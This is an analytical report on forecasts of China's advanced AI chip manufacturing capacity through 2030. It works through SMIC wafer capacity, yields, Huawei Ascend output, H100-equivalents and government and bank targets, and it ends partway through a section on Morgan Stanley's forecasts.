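# Forecasts of China's AI chip manufacturing capacity through 2030

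## What the forecasts count and how wafers become AI compute

China's AI chip manufacturing capacity is the number of processors for training and running AI models that factories in China can produce in a year. It matters because US export controls obstruct the two usual ways to get such processors, which are buying Nvidia's best products and ordering one's own designs from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips. The controls prohibit Chinese firms from using overseas factories for advanced AI chips, so all of that production must happen in China, as the US Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) points out. Forecasts of what Chinese factories could make by 2030 differ several-fold, partly because forecasters disagree about machines and yields, and partly just because some count wafers and others count chips.

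A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. The finished wafer is cut into rectangular pieces called dies. Logic dies do arithmetic and memory dies store data. To make an AI chip, a packaging plant mounts one or more logic dies beside memory on a common base. The memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies. The resulting product, which customers buy, is called an accelerator. Fabs label their manufacturing processes by "node", in nanometres. A smaller number means denser transistors, though the label no longer matches any dimension on the chip. Here, "advanced node" means the 7 nm class or better. A fab's size is usually measured in wafer starts per month (wspm), the number of wafers it begins processing each month.

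### The producers

Nearly all of China's advanced logic chips come from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). In *DeepSeek*, testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen (2025) dated SMIC's first 7 nm chips to July 2021 and described its SN2 plant in Shanghai as the only one in China with an active 7 nm line. SMIC calls its successive 7 nm-class processes N+2 and N+3. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) reported on a teardown of the Huawei phone processor that put N+3 in the 7 nm class, though people sometimes describe it as 5 nm. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, gives N+3's density as 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's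 Rubin chips.

Huawei, which designs the Ascend accelerators and Kirin phone chips, is SMIC's most important customer. Its main accelerator in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. The 950 followed in 2026, and Huawei plans two versions of a 960 for the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei competes with other companies for SMIC's capacity. Fifteen chipmakers are seeking its 7nm capacity, according to the title of a commentary by Liang and Li, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (July 2026).

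Two other groups of fabs are trying to join SMIC in making advanced chips, and one has ties to Huawei. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write that they believe Huawei owns and operates several fabs, and they cite reporting that these could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. Later evidence is more modest and suggests that two firms in this group are still some way from volume production. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the newspaper Nikkei, names PengXinWei as a base for Huawei's research and pilot lines and Dongguan Guangmao as a firm aiming to make chips more advanced than 10 nm.

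Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, is the other entrant. Its foundry business, Huali, was preparing a 7 nm process at Fab 6 in Shanghai, which had previously made 22 nm and 28 nm chips, according to a March 2026 Reuters story published by Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026). Huawei collaborated on the process, and the chip designer Biren was using the line for prototypes. Huali planned capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Reuters could not establish how efficiently the line ran or whose equipment it depended on.

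### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV

A scanner projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer, and the wavelength of its light limits how fine the pattern can be. The narrowest line it can print in a single exposure is about k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture, where the aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts and k cannot go below 0.25. The best immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light and have an aperture of 1.35, which is above 1 because a film of water sits between the lens and the wafer. At best, they can print 36 nm lines separated by 36 nm gaps in one exposure. This pattern repeats every 72 nm, which is too coarse for a 7 nm-class process, whose wiring must repeat roughly every 40 nm.

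TSMC prints the finest layers of its leading nodes with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose 13.5 nm wavelength is short enough for features that small. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, and none has ever gone to China, though industry sources told Allen that ASML was about to ship EUV tools there in early 2020.

So Chinese fabs print a layer in several passes, which is called multipatterning. The simplest method is to split a dense pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches the first set of lines, then prints and etches the second set in the gaps. Another method is to print widely spaced ridges, coat their sides with a thin film and then remove the ridges. This leaves two thin walls in place of each ridge, which doubles the pattern's density. The fab can repeat the process to double it again.

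Every extra pass adds etching and deposition steps, and a misalignment of a few nanometres between passes can ruin the die. If the pass involves another exposure, it also takes up scanner time, so a given set of scanners handles fewer wafers. Epoch AI expects SMIC to be able to push DUV further, but with lower throughput and more risk in the process. Patel and colleagues also say that ASML's older NXT:1980 scanners can do 7 nm-class work, and likely go beyond it, if someone is willing to ignore or subsidise the cost. Forecasts for China therefore depend mainly on scanner numbers and yields, while a forecast for TSMC would depend more on customers' orders.

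### Capacity, wafers, dies and accelerators

Installed capacity is the number of wafers a fab could start each month with the equipment it has. The scarcest type of tool limits a line's capacity. Allen's sources said that at the end of 2024 SMIC had enough immersion scanners for 85,000 wafers a month across SN2 and the neighbouring SN1, which concentrates on the older 14 nm node. But SMIC expected to reach only 50,000 a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025, and the bottleneck had been American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. A forecaster who counted scanners would therefore have reported a much higher capacity for SMIC than one who counted complete lines.

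Actual wafer starts are lower still. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC as a whole used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, so the correction is small if the advanced lines run as full as the rest. Patel and colleagues called 45,000 wspm a conservative estimate of SMIC's advanced-node capacity at the end of 2025. Nikkei's sources, as summarized by TrendForce in February 2026, put national output of such wafers at fewer than 20,000, presumably a month. That gap is too large for the utilization rate to explain. The first figure is capacity and the second is output, but a foundry with a queue of customers is unlikely to leave half of its best lines idle, so forecasters probably disagree about present capacity as well as about 2030.

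The next factor is the share of those wafers used for AI chips. This share is well below 100%, mainly because Huawei's phone chips are made on the same production lines. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. The AI share includes wafers for every designer's AI chips, with Huawei's Ascend chips using the largest part.

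A good die is one that works after manufacturing, and the die yield is the proportion of dies that are good. A die with a defect can still count as good, because designers build in spare circuits that allow it to be sold with part of it switched off. Most Ascend 910B and 910C parts ship with some compute elements disabled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. A yield figure therefore means little without the specification that the dies had to meet.

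Press reports go wrong most often on the number of finished accelerators, the units that remain after packaging. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei would raise Ascend output to as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026, from up to 1 million in 2025, in a story that Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Huawei planned to use those dies in about 600,000 910Cs, with two dies each, and 100,000 units of a successor, with four each, for a total of about 700,000 accelerators, not 1.6 million. The die totals also included dies that Huawei already had in stock, so they did not measure the year's manufacturing.

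### The arithmetic

One line of multiplication connects these quantities:

> accelerators per year = wspm × 12 × AI share × gross dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per package × packaging yield

Gross dies per wafer is the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer, including defective ones. A standard approximation for a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *A* is π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*), where the second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 400 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, it gives about 143. Epoch AI puts each of the two logic dies in an Ascend 950 at about 400 mm².

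For example, a fab or country that starts 20,000 wafers a month, all for AI chips, uses 240,000 a year. Those wafers carry 34.4 million dies. If 40% of the dies work, that leaves 13.8 million, enough for 6.9 million packages of two dies each. If 75% of the packages survive assembly, the result is 5.2 million accelerators. If each has half the arithmetic power of an Nvidia H100, the year's output equals 2.6 million H100s. People in the industry gave the 75% figure to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) for the 910C in early 2025. The other assumptions are round numbers chosen for illustration.

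| Change to the example | Accelerators per year | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 million | 2.6 million |
| 50,000 wspm | 12.9 million | 6.5 million |
| Half the wafers go to AI chips | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |
| Die yield of 20% | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |
| Die yield of 60% | 7.7 million | 3.9 million |
| Packaging yield of 90% | 6.2 million | 3.1 million |
| Four dies per package, twice the power each | 2.6 million | 2.6 million |
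| 910C-sized dies (665 mm²) at the same defect density | 1.6 million | 1.2 million |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, doubling yield raises the compute estimate as much as doubling fab capacity. Small disagreements also compound. If one forecaster's figures for four inputs are each 1.5 times another's, their estimates differ by a factor of about five, even if all the figures are plausible.

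In the row for four dies per package, the number of accelerators halves but total compute stays the same, so unit counts alone can mislead. In the last row, the larger die reduces the number of working dies per wafer in two ways. Only about 80 dies of 665 mm² fit on a wafer, and each is more likely to contain a fatal defect. If defects fall at random with an average density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* without one is e^(−*AD*). A 40% yield at 4 cm² implies a density of 0.23 defects per square centimetre, and at that density only 22% of the larger dies would work. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the 950. The 950 is weaker in raw 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but on these assumptions a wafer of 950 dies delivers about twice as much compute as a wafer of 910C dies. The consultancy TechInsights also treats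 small dies with advanced packaging as China's path to reasonable yields and large volumes in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026).

Multiplying monthly capacity by 12 gives a year's wafer starts only if capacity holds steady all year. Forecasts usually quote capacity at the year's end, so this method overstates output during a steep ramp. A fab that climbs evenly from 10,000 to 20,000 wspm between January and December starts as many wafers as one with a constant 15,000, and the wafers started in the last few months will not become chips until the next year. Epoch AI allows for both effects when it models memory, using a five-month lag from wafer to finished chip. Together they cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese-made HBM by a factor of four.

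The formula is also useful for checking published claims. Allen told Congress that 50,000 wspm, if SMIC gave it all to Ascends, would imply millions of 910Cs a year. With the yields in the last row of the table, the formula gives 3.9 million, which is consistent with his claim. Patel and colleagues wrote that at most 20,000 wspm would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". That cannot be right, at least for the 910 series, because 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even if none are defective. They probably meant millions per year, which would be reasonable.

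### H100-equivalents

Some accelerators are several times as powerful as others, so most forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) before adding them up. A chip's value in H100e is its peak arithmetic throughput divided by that of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI uses throughput on 8-bit numbers, for which the H100's figure is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100. The 910C does not support that 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers instead.

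ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit and Epoch AI's data. It counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs as about 202,000 H100e and 650,000 910Cs as about 499,000, so a 910B is worth a third of an H100 and a 910C a little over three quarters. Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip, although it counts as only half an H100. Both statements are correct because the 950 can do 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, a format in which much AI software now runs, and a measure based on 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic leaves that out.

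Counting chips in H100-equivalents (H100e) also leaves out memory, which is a more serious omission. The two versions of the 950 share a compute die, so each counts as half an H100, but the 950DT can move 4 terabytes of data a second between memory and processor and the 950PR only 1.6. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory repeatedly as the model writes an answer word by word, so the 950DT will be much faster at this task. ChinaTalk gives the example of Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US limits on arithmetic performance. It counts as only 0.15 H100e but is arguably better than an H100 at serving models to users.

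Users also get less than peak throughput. CFR reports that researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, put the 910C's performance at 60% of an H100's, well below its rating. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips are idle more of the time. This matters little for manufacturing forecasts, because H100e still works for comparing one year's Ascend chips with the next year's. But it probably overstates Huawei's performance relative to Nvidia's, at least for training.

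### Ascend output in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and gives a median estimate of 1.5 million for 2026. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The two 2025 estimates agree closely but may not be independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's work for several of its inputs. Bloomberg's sources give lower figures for that year, with roughly 300,000 910Cs and no more than a million dies in all. Each 910C uses two dies, so if the remaining dies went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei would have made about 700,000 accelerators. That total is close to the other estimates, but it represents about a third less compute because far fewer of the chips are 910Cs.

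The 1.5 million chips for 2026 consist of 750,000 950PRs, 320,000 950DTs and 430,000 910Cs, which Epoch AI puts at 880,000 H100e in total. Epoch AI estimated the mix from how much memory of each type Huawei could get, not from how many wafers SMIC could start. It notes that the Wall Street Journal reported the same 1.5 million as Huawei's own expectation. Units nearly double from 2025, but compute rises by only about 60% if one values the 2025 chips at the same rates, because most of the new units are 950s and each counts for fewer H100e than a 910C.

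Huawei publishes no production figures, but in September 2026 it said that more than 1,000 of its 910C supernodes were in use, as TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported. A supernode links many accelerators into one system, and the standard 910C version has 384. If all of them are that size, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. This is a minimum for the number produced, and every estimate above exceeds it when its 910C figures for 2025 and 2026 are combined.

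ChinaTalk credits Huawei with 700,000 H100e to date, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller firms with about 200,000 combined. A forecast of Huawei's Ascend output therefore covers most, but not all, of China's own AI chips.

### The dies from TSMC

The early figures don't show what Chinese fabs can do and can't simply be extended to 2030, because many of the dies came from Taiwan. Huawei used a proxy company to order them from TSMC, in breach of the export controls. CSIS at first estimated that Huawei got more than 2 million dies this way, as Fortune (2025) reported. Patel and colleagues later counted more than 2.9 million, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives about 3 million, which it equates to roughly a million H100s. Notebookcheck reports that teardown specialists found a TSMC die in a 910C, which proves that Huawei used the stock, though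 a single chip can't show how much of its output depended on it.

According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. If all the 2024 chips were single-die 910Bs, the two years' shipments required roughly 2 million dies, or 2.6 million if a quarter of the packages failed. The stock of TSMC dies would have covered even the higher figure, with some left over.

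SMIC was certainly making Ascend dies as well. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more dies than Huawei had memory for. But they also expected Huawei to run out of TSMC dies by the middle of 2026. If both forecasts were right, most of the Ascends Huawei had sold by then contained TSMC dies, and a large part of SMIC's output was in storage. Nobody outside Huawei and SMIC can check this. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* said that the number of 910Bs from SMIC is unknown, and that a high share from TSMC would suggest SMIC was struggling.

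The 950 should be better evidence of capacity, since Epoch AI expects it to depend much more heavily on SMIC, but its value is still limited. At the yields in the worked example, the 1.07 million 950s that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would take only about 4,200 wspm. If SMIC also had to make every die for the year's 430,000 910Cs, the total would be about 9,600 wspm. Halving the yields would double both figures. The 950s alone would then take about 8,400 wspm, which is still less than half of the 20,000 wafers that Nikkei's sources gave as the ceiling on China's advanced output, and less than a fifth of the capacity that Patel and colleagues thought SMIC already had.

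## Forecasts of fast growth in advanced-node wafer capacity

Some forecasters expect China to have more advanced wafers by the late 2020s than its AI chip industry can use, while others think wafers will stay scarce. The optimistic forecasts range from 80,000 wafer starts per month in 2027 to more than 500,000 in 2030. The highest figures are government targets that reporters learned of from anonymous sources, so they deserve less weight than the analysts' own estimates, which are also high.

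### SMIC's growth to 2027

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wspm by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, growing by about a third each year. They called these figures conservative and excluded the fabs that Huawei is building for itself. Their forecast ends in 2027, but if SMIC kept adding 20,000 wspm a year, it would reach 140,000 at the end of 2030, or about 190,000 if it kept growing by a third each year.

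SMIC does not say how much of its capacity is at 7 nm, so outsiders can only check SemiAnalysis's estimate against the company's total expansion, and it fits within that total. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told analysts early in 2026 that the company would add about 40,000 wafers of monthly 300 mm capacity that year across all nodes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. The 15,000 that SemiAnalysis expected at advanced nodes would be a little over a third of that. TrendForce reported that SMIC added 8,000 in the second quarter, slightly below the pace Zhao described, and that the company was reconsidering its plans and might put more equipment into existing fabs with free space.

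SemiAnalysis's claims about chips are harder to accept than its wafer numbers. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. About 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer, so SMIC could make 43 million a year at 45,000 wspm and 77 million at 80,000 wspm, including defective dies. To get 20 million good dies, it would need a die yield of 46% at 45,000 wspm or 26% at 80,000 wspm. The claim is therefore reasonable for 2027 but optimistic for 2025.

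Patel and colleagues also wrote that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory. That would take 10 million good dies, or 13.3 million if a quarter of the packages fail. If SMIC grew evenly from 45,000 to 60,000 wspm, it would start 630,000 advanced wafers that year, with room for about 50 million dies. Roughly one in four of those would have to be a working Ascend die. At a yield of 22%, SMIC could not make enough even if it stopped making phone chips, and Huawei's leftover dies from TSMC would help only a little. At a yield of 50%, Ascend dies would take up about half of the wafers. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to fall well short of 5 million because they thought it would run out of memory first.

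Their remark that 20,000 wspm is enough for millions of Ascend dies a month cannot be true for the 910C's die, and it does not hold for the 950's smaller die either. About 2.9 million 950 dies fit on 20,000 wafers, and at a 40% yield only 1.1 million would work. The remark would be correct if it meant millions of dies a year, because even a 22% yield would give 4.2 million good 910C dies a year.

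SemiAnalysis's wafer estimate has changed little in its later public statements. In early 2026, Tom's Hardware cited the firm's model as showing SMIC close to 50,000 wspm in 2025, slightly above the original 45,000. Its founder, Dylan Patel, discussed when China might outscale the West in chipmaking in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In notes on the interview, Kandek (2026) recorded the reservation that, without EUV, China is making 7 nm chips while TSMC moves to 2 nm, which is a big disadvantage however many wafers China has. The 2025 estimate also predates a US export-control rule of 19 November. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in December that "the status quo is not coming back" after the rule, and they listed fabs among the things that the new US policies affect.

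### The government's targets

The most widely repeated targets come from Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output to meet AI demand*, published in February 2026. Two people told the newspaper that China aimed to raise output of "relatively advanced chips" from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years. Nikkei Asia counts 10 nm and below as advanced, which is slightly broader than the 7 nm class. The article does not give a period for the wafer figures, but they must be monthly, because 20,000 wafers a year would be far too few for Huawei's known output.

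One of the two people also described a target for 2030, and reports of it differ. Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that China is "targeting half a million monthly by 2030", which sounds like a total. The original wording is "an additional 500,000 wafers of capacity", and TrendForce likewise wrote "another 500,000". The total would be about 520,000 if the source was counting from present output, or 600,000 if the new capacity comes on top of the 100,000.

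Either total would require China to double its advanced output every year from early 2026 to the end of 2030. SMIC's entire capacity, including its oldest lines, was equivalent to 1.1 million 200 mm wafers a month in mid-2026, or about 490,000 wafers at 300 mm. China would in effect have to build a second SMIC in under five years, all of it at the most difficult nodes. One anonymous source is decent evidence of what officials want but weak support for a forecast of what fabs will produce.

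The target of 100,000 is more credible. It would require a more than fivefold increase if starting capacity is Nikkei Asia's figure of fewer than 20,000, but only a doubling if it is SemiAnalysis's estimate. Tom's Hardware thought a doubling could be realistic if SMIC had the right equipment, but believed it did not. Nikkei Asia's sources doubted that even a drastic increase would satisfy Chinese demand, and an executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC said the equipment restrictions made it hard to expand capacity very quickly.

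The Swiss bank UBS told clients in a note quoted by Tom's Hardware that China "targets to reach" 150,000 to 160,000 wspm by the end of 2027. UBS based this on discussions with people in the industry and presented it as China's target, not its own forecast. It's unclear which nodes the figure covers. Tom's Hardware takes it to mean 22 or 28 nm and below, but the passage it quotes includes only the word "advanced". If the wider definition is right, the figure can't be compared with SemiAnalysis's 80,000 for the same year.

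UBS's note also said that the "combined capacity expansion" of several advanced fabs could be 50,000 to 60,000 wspm or more in 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure makes more sense as the capacity China added that year than as its total capacity, which is how Tom's Hardware reads it. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 to 50,000 wspm by the end of 2025. If that is right, the national total for a wider range of nodes should have been well above 50,000. Also, if China had only 60,000 wspm at the end of 2026, it would need to add 90,000 or more in 2027 to reach the target. If the figures are yearly additions, they total 80,000 to 110,000 over the two years, leaving at most 40,000 to 80,000 for 2027. But additions of that size are much larger than SemiAnalysis's estimate for SMIC, so UBS's contacts were either counting less advanced nodes or expecting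 large additions from other companies' fabs.

### Supply compared with demand

The brokerage Bernstein forecasts that Chinese companies' supply of AI chips will grow from $16 billion in 2025 to $19 billion in 2026, $39 billion in 2027 and $91 billion in 2028. It expects Chinese demand to rise from $37 billion to $88 billion over the same period. Wccftech reported the main conclusion, that supply could exceed domestic demand by 2028. A forum user, gotodistance, posted the full yearly series in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, and Aigazine has matching figures for every year except 2026. The forecast seems to date from late 2025 or early 2026.

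Converting these values into wafers requires a price per accelerator. Aigazine puts Huawei's projected accelerator revenue for 2026 at about $12 billion, and Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, so the average price is about $8,000. At that price, $91 billion corresponds to 11.4 million accelerators. If each has two dies of 400 mm², 40% of dies work and 75% of packages survive, a wafer provides about 21 accelerators and the year's supply takes about 44,000 wspm. A die yield of 20% would double that to 88,000. Bernstein's forecast therefore does not depend on China meeting the government's targets. SemiAnalysis's 80,000 wspm would be enough if yields were decent and AI chips got more than half of the wafers. The speed would probably be harder to achieve, since supply would have to more than double in 2028 alone.

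Bernstein has put back the date of the surplus at least once. Its earlier report, *中国AI芯片大报告* ("Big report on China's AI chips"), forecast that local suppliers' share of the Chinese market would rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% by 2027. Bernstein's analysts thought the industry could be short of customers by then, and that prices might fall as a result. They now expect shortages to last through 2027, which is consistent with events so far. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had shelved its global rollout of AI chips because Chinese demand exceeded its supply. But a shortage in 2026 can't show whether supply will grow almost fivefold by 2028.

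Demand could also be much higher than $88 billion. In *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, James (2026) described a draft plan for a national network of data centres in which 80% of the chips would be Chinese, and warned that local chip production might not keep up with its 2028 timeline. Goldman Sachs puts the potential Chinese market for AI chips in 2030 at 4.6 trillion yuan (roughly $650 billion), according to Caixin's *高盛：未来10年中国先进制程芯片供需缺口缩至34%* (2026). That is about seven times Bernstein's figure for 2028. With demand anywhere near that level, China would still be short of chips in 2028 even if Bernstein is right about supply.

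Goldman Sachs also appears to be the source of the projection that China will be 66% self-sufficient in advanced nodes by 2035. Li (2026) reported that figure in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, published in the trade publication DigiTimes. Three days earlier, Caixin had covered a Goldman report that projected a 34% supply gap in 2035 for logic chips at 7 nm and below, which is equivalent to 66% self-sufficiency. Goldman expects Chinese demand for wafers at these nodes to grow by 17% a year from 2025, to 619,000 a month in 2035. Meeting 66% of that demand would require about 409,000 wafers a month, less than the government reportedly wants to add by 2030.

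If demand grows evenly at Goldman's rate, it will be roughly 282,000 wafers a month in 2030. Self-sufficiency should still be below 66%, so Chinese supply would be under 186,000 wafers a month. SMIC's capacity would be close to that figure if it continued to grow by a third each year. AI would use only part of this supply. Goldman expects demand from AI servers to grow by 42% a year. If that rate applies to wafers, AI servers can need no more than about 107,000 wafers a month in 2030, because a higher figure growing at that rate would exceed Goldman's forecast of demand for all uses in 2035.

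| Source | Date | What it covers | Wafers per month | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 7 nm and below, SMIC only | 45,000 at end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | Estimate |
| Nikkei Asia | February 2026 | 10 nm and below | 100,000 in one to two years | Government target, two sources |
| Nikkei Asia | February 2026 | 10 nm and below | An additional 500,000 by 2030 | Government target, one source |
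| UBS, in Tom's Hardware | Early 2026 | "Advanced", possibly 28 nm and below | 150,000 to 160,000 at end of 2027 | Government target, from industry contacts |
| Bernstein, in gotodistance | Late 2025 or early 2026 | AI chips only | About 44,000 in 2028 | Forecast, converted from $91 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, in Caixin | August 2026 | 7 nm and below | About 409,000 in 2035 | Forecast, calculated from demand and self-sufficiency |

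### Why capacity could grow this fast

Money is unlikely to be the main constraint. Goldman expects the Chinese chip industry's capital spending to reach $82 billion in 2030, as reported in Eastmoney's *高盛上调预测：2030年中国芯片业资本开支将达820亿美元* (2026). This is 79% more than Goldman forecast a year earlier, though the total includes spending on memory and mature nodes. Goldman also estimates that four buyers of the chips, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, will together spend about $102 billion on AI in 2026.

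Under the export controls, those buyers have few alternatives to chips from Chinese fabs. James describes this as a captive market for SMIC, which raised wafer prices in 2026 while its quarterly profit nearly tripled to $479 million. A foundry with captive buyers can pass on the cost of extra exposures and failed dies. SMIC's revenue is weaker evidence of growth at 7 nm. Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC had record third-quarter sales of $3.19 billion, which Zhao attributed to AI-related demand. But the products Zhao named were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which don't need advanced nodes.

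The government also helps decide how much advanced capacity each chip designer receives, according to Nikkei Asia's sources. Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Sugon and smaller firms such as Moore Threads and MetaX. The government's role makes it easier to move wafers from phone chips to AI chips. Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for Huawei to make so many phone chips, since other Chinese phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi can still get theirs from TSMC. Huawei would have to sacrifice part of its phone business, but China would still have enough phones.

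High costs may also matter less in China because Huawei plans to get better chips by using more silicon. Its LogicFolding technique stacks one logic die on another to raise transistor density without EUV. In the Bernstein note *China Semis*, Lin, Ma and Cui (2026) suggest that the first version may combine an N+3 die with an N+2 die. They expect the approach to sustain demand for SMIC's most advanced lines but warn that heat, yield and cost could hold it back. The extra demand gives SMIC a reason to expand, but each stacked chip uses more wafer area, so some of the new capacity would go into better chips rather than more chips.

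The optimists' case is most open to doubt on equipment. Patel and colleagues argue that Chinese firms bought years' worth of tools before controls took effect. The US usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment rules and expects their governments to adopt matching ones, but those governments often do so six months later or not at all. Chinese fabs place rush orders in the meantime. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up 27% in a year, and went from buying almost nothing in 2022 to being the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues also think that Chinese firms may have diverted more than $30 billion of imported tools, which would help equip Huawei's fabs.

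A stockpile only helps if it contains every type of tool that a production line needs. Zhao told analysts that SMIC had bought some key equipment in advance but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so the tools might not form working lines in 2026. Zhao did not say which nodes the tools were for. If they were for 7 nm, counts of purchased machines overstate usable capacity, and the American Enterprise Institute's scanner-based estimate may do the same.

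Chinese toolmakers could fill some of these gaps. Goldman expects their share of the domestic market by value to rise from 26% in 2025 to 38% in 2028, as they move beyond etching and deposition into ion implantation and inspection. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein, told Nikkei Asia that domestic equipment had made meaningful progress except in lithography. *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (Yu, 2026) describes Chinese firms as expanding at a "near-frenzied" pace. They could continue for some time with lithography scanners they already own. But if foreign firms still supply 62% of the market in 2028, export controls could block a lot of equipment.

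### New fabs outside SMIC's Shanghai base

SMIC's own expansion is the safest part of the forecast because it copies a process that already works. Three people told Nikkei Asia that SMIC co-chief executive Liang Mong-Song was helping its Beijing plants reproduce the method used in Shanghai. But one of Nikkei Asia's sources said the quality and quantity of SMIC's output were still the key bottleneck.

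Hua Hong has less experience at these nodes. Nikkei Asia's sources said it joined the effort because central and local governments demanded more advanced production, and that Huawei gave it some technical support. Lin and colleagues expect Hua Hong to acquire Huali, the affiliate preparing the 7 nm line in Shanghai. Huali plans for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. That is small compared with any of the national totals, but a working line would give China a second company that could expand at 7 nm.

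Huawei's network could add much more capacity, but forecasters know far less about it. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created to copy foreign machines, has raised $2.8 billion, and Patel and colleagues say the money is going into fabs dedicated to Huawei and staffed by its employees. Dongguan Guangmao, backed by Huawei and the Dongguan city government, was founded only in late 2023. Nikkei Asia reports that JHICC, a blacklisted former memory maker, lets Chinese suppliers test their tools and materials on a working production line. These projects could matter a good deal by 2030. SemiAnalysis thought they might produce a surge in 2026, citing reports that Huawei's fabs might together outproduce SMIC, but that surge has not yet happened. In August 2026, James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry.

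## Forecasts that advanced wafers will remain scarce

Forecasts of continued scarcity rest on China's low output of advanced wafers and the time it takes to add capacity. Two sources estimate output in 2025 or early 2026 at only about 20,000 wafers a month, which Huawei's phones, its accelerators and many other designers have to share. Some equipment takes more than two years to arrive, and turning a wafer into an accelerator then takes about eight months. If these estimates are right, advanced wafers will remain scarce until at least 2028, whatever the government's targets. But most of the forecasts behind this view end in 2027 or 2028, so they are better evidence about the next two years than about 2030.

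### Morgan Stanley's cut and later revisions

In 2025 Morgan Stanley made one of the lowest wafer forecasts. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, reported from an extract shared on social media that the bank expected SMIC to make 7,000 AI-chip wafers a month that year and 18,000 at best by 2027. The bank also cut its forecast of Chinese AI chip revenue in 2027 from 286.5 billion yuan to 136 billion. (Zafar gives these sums in millions and as SMIC's revenue, but the bank's later updates show that they are billions and cover China's AI chips as a whole.)

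The stated reason was SMIC's low yield, about 30% for the Ascend 910B. Low yield explains the cut in revenue, because failed dies can't be sold, but it doesn't limit how many wafers a fab can start. That limit probably came from equipment. When the bank became more optimistic in October 2025, it said the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC had replaced imported machines that used to hold back advanced production.

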